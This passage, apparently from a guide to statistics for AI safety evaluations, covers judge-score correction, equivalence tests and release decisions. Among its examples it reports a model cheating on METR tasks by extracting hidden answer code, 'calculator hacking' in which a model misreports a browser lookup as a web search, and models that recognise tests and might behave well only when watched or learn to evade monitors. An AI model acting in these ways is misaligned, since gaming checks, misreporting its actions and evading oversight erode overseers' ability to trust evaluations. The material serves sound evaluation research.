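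4. The evaluator adds that average to the judge's average over all runs.
5. The evaluator computes an interval that reflects both the variation in the judge's scores and the uncertainty of the correction.

Suppose the judge flagged 60 of version A's 2,000 runs, or 3%. People label 200 of these runs, including six that the judge flagged. They confirm two of the six flags and find no cases that the judge missed. In this sample, the human rate minus the judge's rate is $(2-6)/200$, or −2 percentage points, so the corrected rate for version A is 1%.

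Simply subtracting 2 points from the judge's rate would give the same estimate but leave out the uncertainty from having only 200 human labels. Arawjo warns that this shortcut makes the interval much too narrow. In this example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1 point, compared with 0.7 points for the 200 human labels alone, so adding the judge's scores made the estimate less precise.

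A refinement called PPI++ fixes this by giving the judge's scores a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar j_{\text{all}} - \bar j_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average human label, and the two $\bar j$ terms are the judge's averages over all runs and over the labelled runs. A weight of 0 removes the judge's scores from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the five-step method above. The best weight for these data is about a third, which lowers the standard error to 0.6 points.

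The benefit depends on $\rho$, here the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally precise without a judge:

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N_{\text{labelled}}}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - N_{\text{labelled}}/N)}$$

In the example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.33, so 200 labels combined with the judge's scores give about the same precision as 283 labels without the judge. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2. A high $\rho^2$ is harder to reach when the behaviour is rare. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity has a $\rho^2$ of 0.78 for a behaviour that occurs in half of all runs, but only 0.30 for one that occurs in 1.1%.

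The labelled runs have to be a random sample. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can become biased if the labels come from a different mix of cases from the unlabelled runs. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity stays valid in that situation if the judge's error rates stay the same. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition. The labelled runs should not have been used to tune the judge's instructions.

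With only 200 runs per version, the company should probably have people read all of them. If they read only the six flagged runs and a random 60 of the 194 unflagged ones, and find no missed cases, up to seven of the 194 could still be missed cases, at 95% confidence.

### Why agreement with people is not enough

Researchers often check a judge against human labels, report good agreement and then run their statistical tests on the uncorrected scores. Arawjo simulated this practice using judges with various biases. For ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when two standard measures of agreement were between about 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the false-positive rate, but the rate was still about 37% instead of 5% at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

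A likely reason is that a judge can rank answers much as people do and still score one condition slightly too high. The less random noise in its scores, the more likely this small bias is to produce a false positive. The false-positive rate stayed near 5% for simulated judges without such a bias, so the 37% does not apply to every judge with that level of agreement.

Arawjo also found the problem in real data. Six language models scored 860 essays by students learning English, and Arawjo compared the average scores for four essay topics. The models appeared to be in "substantial agreement" with human raters (kappa = 0.66), and a test on the models' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). But scores from trained human raters for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had mainly overrated essays on one topic. After correction with 30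 human labels per topic, the p-value rose to 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random sets of labels, 5% of them gave a significant result.

Judge bias can also hide a real effect. In simulated data, scores from a judge biased toward long answers showed no benefit from instructions to write plainly. The true improvement was 1.5 points on a 25-point scale, and the corrected estimate was 1.4.

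These corrections all assume that the human labels are correct. The bias remains if the people labelling the runs make the same systematic errors as the judge, or disagree about what counts as misbehaviour.

### Report results under every defensible choice

An analyst's scoring rules can matter more than sampling error, as METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On its software tasks, METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

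METR could score these attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The interval for the standard rule contains neither of the other estimates, because it accounts only for sampling error under that rule. More runs would narrow the intervals but would not make the three estimates agree.

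Each rule also measures capability imperfectly. Counting cheating as failure understates what the model can do if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, so the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.

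METR reported all three estimates and called none of them robust. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, the model's developer. That conclusion is therefore only as strong as this other evidence. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

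An evaluator can follow the same practice on purpose, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. The evaluator lists the reasonable options for each choice before seeing the results, analyses every combination and reports all the answers. Suppose two of version A's six cases are borderline, because the agent deleted a log and then restored it, and that the software crashed in ten of the clean runs before the agent could misbehave. This gives four combinations:

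| Borderline cases | Crashed runs | Observed rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Keep | 3.0% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Count | Exclude | 3.2% | 1.5% to 6.7% |
| Don't count | Keep | 2.0% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| Don't count | Exclude | 2.1% | 0.8% to 5.3% |

The estimated rate of misbehaviour depends on how misbehaviour is defined, but hardly at all on how crashes are handled. Both choices matter far less than how common the two bad scenarios are in real use. Depending on that frequency, the rate in deployment could be anywhere from 0.03% to 15%.

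The evaluator should identify the choice that changes the decision and argue for one option on its merits, rather than average the rows or count how many support a conclusion. The choices aren't random draws from a population, and adding several similar options would shift the average. Options that nobody would defend, such as counting crashes as misbehaviour, should stay out of the table because they make the result look more uncertain than it is.

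### How well tests predict deployment

Tests tuned to provoke misbehaviour, like those of Järviniemi and colleagues, can't forecast its rate in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast that rate from real conversations with an older model. They removed the last reply from each conversation, had the new model write its own, and used an automated judge to check the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they tested the forecasts by applying the same judge to the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

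The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of a behaviour would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 comparisons where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have led earlier models to misbehave, predicted the direction correctly in only 7 of the 13, about what chance would give.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5 and that the largest errors can be about ten times bigger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

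Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

The evidence that the simulation beats OpenAI's usual tests at predicting rates also depends on the version of the analysis. The p-value was 0.13 for the forecasts that Williams and colleagues registered before release, and 0.006 after they improved the simulation without looking at the outcomes. It rose to 0.047 when they corrected errors they found after seeing the outcomes. They report all three values and don't treat the last as confirmatory.

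Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because developers can improve the simulated environment. But Williams and colleagues used the same judge before and after release, so a consistent judge error would affect both rates and might not show up as a forecasting error. Their results show how well the simulation predicts the rates flagged by the judge, which may differ from the true rates.

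The main results also cover only ChatGPT conversations, and an office agent is harder to simulate because its tools depend on files and services that change. For coding agents inside OpenAI, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only services, a detector asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. The company could try this with its own agent if it has records from an earlier version. Outside evaluators rarely have such records, but public data can partly replace them. With older public ChatGPT conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones.

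### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better in the test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It classified 99% to 100% of the runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Unprompted remarks that this might be a test of its alignment appeared in the model's written reasoning in 27% of runs in tests for scheming and 0.02% of real conversations.

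Recognising a test when asked doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one, and recognition often relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. But a detectable difference between tests and real use removes one reason for trusting a clean test result. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a coding assistant that passes 1,000 tests before being used 10,000 times. The example assumes a 50% prior chance that the assistant is misaligned, and that a misaligned one would write insecure code in 1% of tasks. If a misaligned assistant can't tell tests from real use, its chance of passing every test is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, so after 1,000 clean tests the evaluator can be almost sure that the assistant is aligned.

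That conclusion fails if a misaligned assistant always behaves well in tests it recognises. Only the tests that it doesn't recognise then provide evidence. Extending the example gives these probabilities:

| Share of tests that a misaligned assistant recognises | Probability of misalignment after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 99% | 47% |
| All | 50% |

In the last row, aligned and misaligned assistants are both certain to pass, so the tests provide no information. Running a million more would leave the probability at 50%, and we would still expect a misaligned assistant to write insecure code about 100 times in 10,000 uses.

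### Widen the conclusion by a stated range of bias

When an evaluator can't correct a bias but can limit its size, the limit should widen the interval. Suppose the deployment rate is between $1/k$ and $k$ times the rate in the test population. If the 95% interval for the test population runs from $l$ to $u$, the interval for deployment runs from

$$\frac{l}{k} \quad\text{to}\quad k\,u$$

The new interval has at least 95% coverage if the stated range of bias is right. If the evaluator is only 90% sure of that range, the combined confidence could be as low as 85%.

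Allowing for shared scenarios, one interval for version A's flagged rate was 0.8% to 10.8%. If the test rate could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, the interval widens to 0.4% to 22%, and with a factor of 5 it widens to 0.2% to 54%. The company can't assume that the factor of 1.5 from OpenAI's study applies here, because that was a median error rather than an upper limit, and it came from simulated chat conversations rather than 20 handwritten office scenarios. The bias could also go in either direction, since scenarios written to provoke misbehaviour tend to make the test rate too high, while a model that recognises tests may make it too low.

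If nobody can defend a particular range for the bias, the evaluator can calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Version C's upper bound is 1.5% if every scenario has the same rate. If the company would accept any rate below 5%, its conclusion then holds unless misbehaviour is more than 3.3 times as common in deployment as in the test. If C's cases cluster as version A's did, the upper bound is 4.8%, and the conclusion would change if misbehaviour were 5% more common in deployment than in the test.

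Some biases have no defensible range. Past conversations can't show how a model will use a tool it hasn't been given, or how users will respond to the tool. The 20 scenarios don't show whether version C would act differently if it knew nobody was checking. The judge can also miss deception that the model leaves out of its written reasoning. An invented percentage for any of these would look like a measurement, so the company should instead state its result with a condition, for example that version C's rate on the 20 scenarios is below 1.5% if the agent behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

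More of the same tests cannot provide evidence for that condition. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour were easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. OpenAI monitored the model's use inside the company, shared incidents with METR and did not train the model's written reasoning to look acceptable. METR warned that a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

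## Decide whether an effect is large enough to matter

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, and practically significant if the effect is large enough to change what the company should do. A result can be either one without the other.

Suppose an evaluator runs two versions of a model a million times each, and they misbehave in 3.00% and 3.06% of runs. The p-value is 0.013, and the 95% interval for the difference is 0.01 to 0.11 percentage points. The difference is probably real, but few companies would choose between the versions because of six extra cases in 10,000 runs. By contrast, a sixfold fall in misbehaviour between versions A and B would matter a great deal, but with 200 runs per version the p-value is 0.12.

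The same p-value can come from an effect that may be large enough to matter or from one that is too small. In an example from Patra and Jha, a school district tests a reading app, having decided that a gain of less than 0.2 standard deviations wouldn't justify the cost. A trial with 100 pupils per group finds a gain of 0.30, and one with 10,000 per group finds a gain of 0.03. Both have a p-value of 0.034. The small trial's 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58, so the app may or may not be worth buying. The large trial's interval runs from 0.002 to 0.058, so the app probably helps a little and isn't worth buying.

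### Set the margin of concern

The district's 0.2 is a margin of concern, the smallest rate or effect that would change the decision. Evaluators have to choose it before seeing the data, because an evaluator who already knows that an interval ends at 2.8% can find a reason to set the margin at 3%.

For a rate of misbehaviour, the margin depends on how much harm the company will accept, how often the agent could misbehave, and how many cases its safeguards would stop:

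$$\text{margin} = \frac{H}{N\,(1-s)\,h}$$

Here $H$ is the largest acceptable harm per month, $N$ is the number of monthly tasks like those in the test, $s$ is the share of cases that safeguards stop, and $h$ is the average harm from a case that gets through. Suppose the agent does 50,000 such tasks a month, a monitor stops 90% of misbehaviour, each remaining case costs \$400 to fix, and the company will accept losses of \$100,000 a month. The margin is then 5%.

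The margin is only as reliable as these inputs. If the monitor stops 80% of cases instead of 90%, the margin halves to 2.5%, and without a monitor it is 0.5%. The monitor's success rate should be measured on the kind of misbehaviour at issue, since hidden actions may be harder to catch than the examples used to test the monitor.

For severe harm, the margin can be too small to test. If each case cost \$40 million, the margin would be 1 in 2 million, and by the rule of three the company would need about 6 million runs without a single case to show that the rate was below the margin. It would have to limit what the agent can do or add safeguards instead.

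The same calculation gives a margin for a difference between versions. A change of 1 percentage point means 500 more or fewer cases a month, of which 50 get past the monitor and cost \$20,000 in total. If version B's safety training costs about \$20,000 a month by making the agent less useful, the training is worthwhile only if it cuts misbehaviour by at least 1 point. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI, similarly recommends judging an effect against the baseline, the costs, the scale of use and how critical the task is.

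### Compare the interval with zero and with the margin

An evaluator who has set a margin can compare the whole interval with it, not just check whether the interval contains zero. The table shows invented intervals for the change in the misbehaviour rate, with a margin of 1 percentage point in either direction. A positive change means more misbehaviour.

| 90% interval for the change, in points | What the evaluator can claim |
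|---|---|
| 1.5 to 4.0 | Misbehaviour rose by enough to matter |
| 0.3 to 3.0 | Misbehaviour rose, perhaps by enough to matter |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | Misbehaviour rose, but by too little to matter |
| −0.5 to 0.6 | Any change is too small to matter |
| −4.0 to 0.6 | Misbehaviour did not rise by enough to matter, and may have fallen |
| −2.0 to 3.0 | Neither a harmful rise nor a useful fall can be ruled out |

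The third and fourth rows both support a claim that the change is negligible, although only one of their intervals contains zero. The last three intervals all contain zero, so none of those differences would be significant in an ordinary test, but only two of the three intervals rule out a harmful rise.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An ordinary test starts from the hypothesis that there is no difference and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as the margin. With an estimated change $\hat d$, a standard error SE and a margin $\Delta$, the evaluator declares the versions equivalent if

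$$\hat d - 1.645\,\text{SE} > -\Delta \quad\text{and}\quad \hat d + 1.645\,\text{SE} < \Delta$$

Each condition is a one-sided test with a 5% error rate, so statisticians call the procedure "two one-sided tests". It declares equivalence when the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margins. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, because the true change can't be beyond both margins at once.

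A non-inferiority test uses only the condition for the harmful direction. It tests whether the new version is worse by the margin or more, so a version can't fail for being better. This is usually the right test for a safety claim.

The absence of a significant difference doesn't establish safety, because a small enough experiment will rarely detect a difference even when one exists. Suppose two versions each misbehaved in 6 of 200 runs. The observed difference is zero and the p-value is 1, the highest possible, but Newcombe's 90% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 3.1 percentage points to a rise of 3.1, so the new version could have twice the old one's rate. Requiring developers to pass a non-inferiority test, instead of only reporting "no significant difference", gives them a reason to do more runs rather than fewer.

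If both versions truly misbehave in 3% of runs, a non-inferiority test with a 1-percentage-point margin needs about 3,600 independent runs per version to have an 80% chance of passing. An equivalence test with the same margin needs about 5,000.

### Apply the tests to versions A and B

For versions A and B, Newcombe's 90% interval for the change runs from a fall of 5.2 points to a fall of 0.3. If the runs are independent and the margin is 1 point, version B passes the non-inferiority test, because the interval excludes a rise of 1 point or more. This doesn't show that the two versions are equivalent, because B may be much better. The company also can't claim that the training is worth its cost, because the fall may be smaller than 1 point.

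This interval excludes zero but the 95% interval didn't, so the claim that misbehaviour fell at all depends on the choice of method. The non-inferiority result holds whichever method is used, at least for these 20 scenarios.

It is uncertain whether B is even non-inferior to A across the wider population of scenarios, because the result depends on where B's single case of misbehaviour occurred. If it was in A's worst scenario, the 90% interval from the scenario-by-scenario comparison has an upper limit of a 0.5-point rise, and B passes. If it was in a scenario where A never misbehaved, the upper limit is a 1.4-point rise, and B fails.

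Passing would show only that B isn't much worse than A, which may itself be unsafe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often argue for safety by comparison with an existing system that was never formally certified. Small losses can also add up. If each new version is allowed to be up to 1 point worse than the one before, five updates could make the system almost 5 points worse without any version failing.

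The company should therefore also compare B's own rate with the 5% margin. The upper limit of B's Wilson interval is 2.8% if the runs are independent, which is below the margin, but 6.9% if B's cases cluster as A's did, which is above it.

### The novice trial

A margin matters just as much in experiments on people. One concern is that language models could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a physical laboratory with harmless materials. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and language models (77). The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off.

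Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no protocols. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance as success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

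Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded in all three. The table gives the differences and risk ratios, where a ratio above 1 means a higher success rate in the language-model group.

| Outcome | Difference in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
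| Growing cells | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants with near-complete attendance, the p-value was 0.025, but this would not be significant after Holm's correction for the four individual tasks that were secondary outcomes.

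The trial had much less power than planned. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, and chose the sample size to give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks were much harder than expected. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

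After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks. They estimated that language models would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the main outcome has the same upper limit by coincidence, but it describes a different quantity. Fitting a log-normal curve to the reported interval gives the approximate probability that the effect exceeds any given margin.

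| Margin of concern for a typical task | Excluded by the 95% interval? | Approximate probability that the effect is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | No | 41% |
| 2 times | No | 13% |
| 3 times | Yes | 1% |
| 5 times | Yes | under 0.01% |

The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a threefold average effect and no evidence against a 1.5-fold one. Someone who considers a doubling dangerous can't treat the result as reassuring, even though the main outcome was slightly worse with language models.

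The conclusion can also depend on whether the margin is a difference or a ratio. The interval for the main outcome excludes the planned difference of 21.6 percentage points, but not the planned ratio of about 2.1. The internet group's success rate was about a third of what the researchers had expected, so even a large ratio would have meant few extra successes.

Other results suggest that language models helped somewhat. Participants who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average. With more time, that progress might have led to more completed tasks.

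The estimate is also an average over novices, while a safety margin may concern the most capable or persistent user. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. They simplified parts of the process, 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image for analysis, and newer tools make fewer errors with genetic sequences; the intervals don't account for any of this.

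### The dispute over error rates

Two 2026 proposals would apply different standards to such trials. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that missing a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. They ask for at least 95% power, at a significance level of 0.05, to detect the smallest effect of safety concern. The chance of missing an effect of that size would then be at most 5%, compared with 20% under the usual standard of 80% power. They also recommend lenient corrections for multiple tests, and equivalence tests when a result isn't significant.

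*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts more weight on avoiding false positives. It sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, because early studies in a young field set precedents and researchers have many ways to analyse their data. It allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for very large preregistered studies. The guidelines haven't yet been tested in practice.

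The stricter threshold of 0.005 comes from a 2018 proposal by Benjamin and colleagues. Part of the reasoning, as Patra and Jha explain, is that under common assumptions, data with a p-value of 0.05 are at most about 2.5 times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. At 0.005, the maximum is about 14 times. Other statisticians replied that the threshold should depend on the costs of each error, the plausibility of the claim and the sample size.

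The two proposals limit different errors, so a large enough study can satisfy both. The table shows the sample size needed under each standard, using two-sided tests and the normal approximation. The last column is for a trial designed to detect a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate.

| Significance level and power | Sample size relative to the usual standard | Participants per group |
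|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 80% (usual standard) | 1 | 320 |
| 0.05 and 95% | 1.7 | 530 |
| 0.005 and 80% | 1.7 | 540 |
| 0.005 and 95% | 2.5 | 800 |

The proposals conflict when the sample size is fixed. With 530 participants per group, lowering the significance level from 0.05 to 0.005 would raise the chance of missing a true doubling from 5% to 21%.

The margin matters more than either standard. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of a concerning effect. Detecting that increase from a baseline of 6.6%, with 95% power at the 0.05 level, would take 50 to 60 people per group, fewer than the novice trial had. The trial was therefore large enough to detect a fivefold increase but far too small to detect a twofold one. The paper doesn't derive the figure of five, and a fivefold increase has very different implications when the baseline is 1 in a million than when it is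 10%.

The proposed ratio can also be infinite by chance. It is infinite if nobody succeeds without AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has given people a wholly new ability. But if the true success rate were 3% in both groups, a trial the size of the novice trial would have about a 9% chance of producing an infinite ratio.

The evaluator can remove much of the remaining conflict by testing the safety claim directly with a non-inferiority test. This test starts from the hypothesis that the hazard exists, so its significance level limits missed hazards, whereas the significance level of an ordinary test limits false alarms. A stricter level in a non-inferiority test therefore makes it harder to declare a model safe.

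Different uses of a result also call for different standards of evidence. A p-value of 0.03 for a dangerous effect is too weak to establish a general finding about AI, but it may be reason enough to delay a release and run a larger test. How much evidence should trigger a delay depends on how much harm would come from delaying a safe model and from releasing a dangerous one.

### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

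When a study is small, only a large observed effect can be significant. Suppose the true rates of versions A and B are 3% and 0.5%, a difference of 2.5 points. With 200 runs per version, Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the observed difference is at least 3 points, for example six cases for A and none for B. Any significant result that shows a higher rate for A therefore overstates the true difference.

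About 31% of such experiments would reach significance, and their estimates would average 4.0 points, 1.6 times the true difference of 2.5. The average over all the experiments would still be 2.5. With 1,000 runs per version, nearly every experiment would reach significance and the exaggeration would almost vanish.

The novice trial would have had the same problem if its main result had been significant. With five successes in the internet group, the language-model group would have needed 13 for a significant result, a risk ratio of about 2.6. If the true ratio had been 1.4, that result would have made language models look far more dangerous than they were.

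Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and a stricter threshold alone makes it worse. At 0.005, the smallest significant difference between versions A and B would be 4.5 points, and only about 6% of experiments would reach it. The stricter threshold reduces false findings, but a larger sample is needed to avoid exaggerating the true ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore tells researchers to use the stricter level when they calculate the sample size. It also reports that effects in replications of social and behavioural studies are typically less than half as large as in the originals.

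An inflated estimate can lead to either kind of decision error. Overestimating a hazard can cause a false alarm, and overestimating a safeguard's benefit can lead a company to release a model that is less safe than it expects. As with tuned scenarios, new runs give a fairer estimate.

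## Choose an action from uncertain results

The company has a posterior for each version's rate and must decide what to release. A version is unsafe if its true rate is above the company's margin of concern, 5%.

### The expected-loss rule

Let $P$ be the probability that a version is unsafe, given the data. If the company releases it, there is a probability $P$ that this is a missed hazard, which costs $C_M$. If the company holds it back, there is a probability $1-P$ that this is a false alarm, which costs $C_F$. The right decision costs nothing in either case. Releasing has the lower expected loss, or ties, when

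$$P\,C_M \le (1-P)\,C_F$$

Dividing both sides by $(1-P)\,C_M$ gives

$$\frac{P}{1-P} \le \frac{1}{L}, \qquad L = \frac{C_M}{C_F}$$

The company needs to know only the loss ratio, $L$, and not the size of each loss. If a missed hazard is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the company should release only if $P$ is at most 1/11, or about 9%.

With a uniform prior and independent runs, version A has a 12% chance of a rate above 5%. The odds that it is safe are therefore about 7.3 to 1, so release makes sense only if the loss ratio is below about 7.3. The table repeats the calculation for the other analyses of the same 200 runs.

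| Analysis of version A | Probability that the rate exceeds 5% | Highest loss ratio that justifies release |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, prior from the predecessor | 6% | 15 |
| Independent runs, Jeffreys prior | 9% | 10 |
| Independent runs, uniform prior | 12% | 7.3 |
| Hierarchical model, Jeffreys prior on the mean | 32% | 2.1 |
| Hierarchical model, uniform prior on the mean | 45% | 1.2 |

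Accounting for shared scenarios changes the answer more than any choice of prior does. Under the hierarchical model with uniform priors, the company should hold back version A unless it thinks the two errors are about equally bad.

Suppose releasing an unsafe version costs \$1 million and holding back a safe one costs \$100,000. If version A has a 12% chance of being unsafe, the expected loss is \$121,000 from releasing it and \$88,000 from holding it back. The same method can compare more than two options. Suppose having a person approve risky actions costs \$30,000 and prevents 80% of the loss from an unsafe version. Releasing A with approvals then has an expected loss of about \$54,000, the lowest of the three. If the chance that A is unsafe were 45%, the expected loss would be \$120,000 from releasing it with approvals and \$55,000 from holding it back, so the company should hold it back.

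The loss ratio depends on whose losses the company counts. If customers would bear \$900,000 of the \$1 million and the company counts only its own losses, the ratio is 1 and the company would release version A under every analysis in the table.

A single cutoff also treats a rate of 5.1% as being as bad as 50%. If harm grows with the rate, the company should instead average the loss over the whole posterior. This matters most for the hierarchical model, which puts more probability on very high rates.

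### How much evidence a clean result must carry

We can also use the rule in reverse to find how large a test must be before a clean result would justify release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) does this for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful outputs.

Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the harm rate is $p$, which is unacceptable, and that it is half of that, which is acceptable. The prior odds, $O_0$, are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second before the test. If all $n$ runs are clean, the evaluator multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio

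$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

The expected-loss rule allows release when $O_0\Lambda \le 1/L$, so the likelihood ratio must be no higher than

$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, $\tau$ is 0.01. Solving for $n$ gives the middle row of the table. The top row also matches figures in the paper, and the bottom row extends them.

| Loss ratio, with even prior odds | Clean runs needed if $p$ is 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
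|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 1,000 | 1,372 | 13,806 | 138,145 |

A test needs only 50% more runs when the loss from a missed hazard rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, but ten times as many when the harm is ten times rarer. An evaluator can therefore plan a test with a rough loss ratio, but has to be clear about which harm rate is unacceptable.

Kaur uses these results to argue against the claim that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model answers all of them cleanly, the odds shift by a factor of 14 in favour of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate. Starting from even odds, that supports release at any loss ratio up to 14. The same result favours a rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by a factor of only 1.3.

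The paper also finds that, at the 1% rate, a clean result on AdvBench carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with exactly one harmful output. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 attempts.

With a budget of 100,000 runs, a loss ratio of 100 and even odds, a clean result can't justify release if the unacceptable rate is below about 1 in 11,000. Kaur concludes that at such rates developers should rely on other evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. This limit applies to counts of clean runs. Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used to estimate small probabilities, can assess lower rates because it also uses each answer's probability.

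### Test the detection assumptions

The figure of 915 runs assumes that runs are independent, that one scoring rule applies throughout, and that an unacceptable model would show harm in the test at the rate $p$. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with the loss ratio kept at 100.

| Assumption | Clean runs needed if $p$ is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|
| As in the paper | 915 |
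| Prior odds of 1 to 9 that the model is unacceptable | 478 |
| The acceptable rate is a tenth of $p$, not half | 509 |
| The judge misses half of all harmful outputs | 1,836 |
| Ten runs per scenario, clustered like version A's | about 3,000 |

Kaur acknowledges the clustering problem and recommends a beta-binomial model over simply dividing the number of runs by the design effect. Clustering could change the decision on version C. Starting from even odds between rates of 5% and 2.5%, release at a loss ratio of 100 requires 178 clean runs, and version C had 200. But if those runs provide only as much information as 61 independent ones, they shift the odds by a factor of about five, which supports release only at a loss ratio below five.

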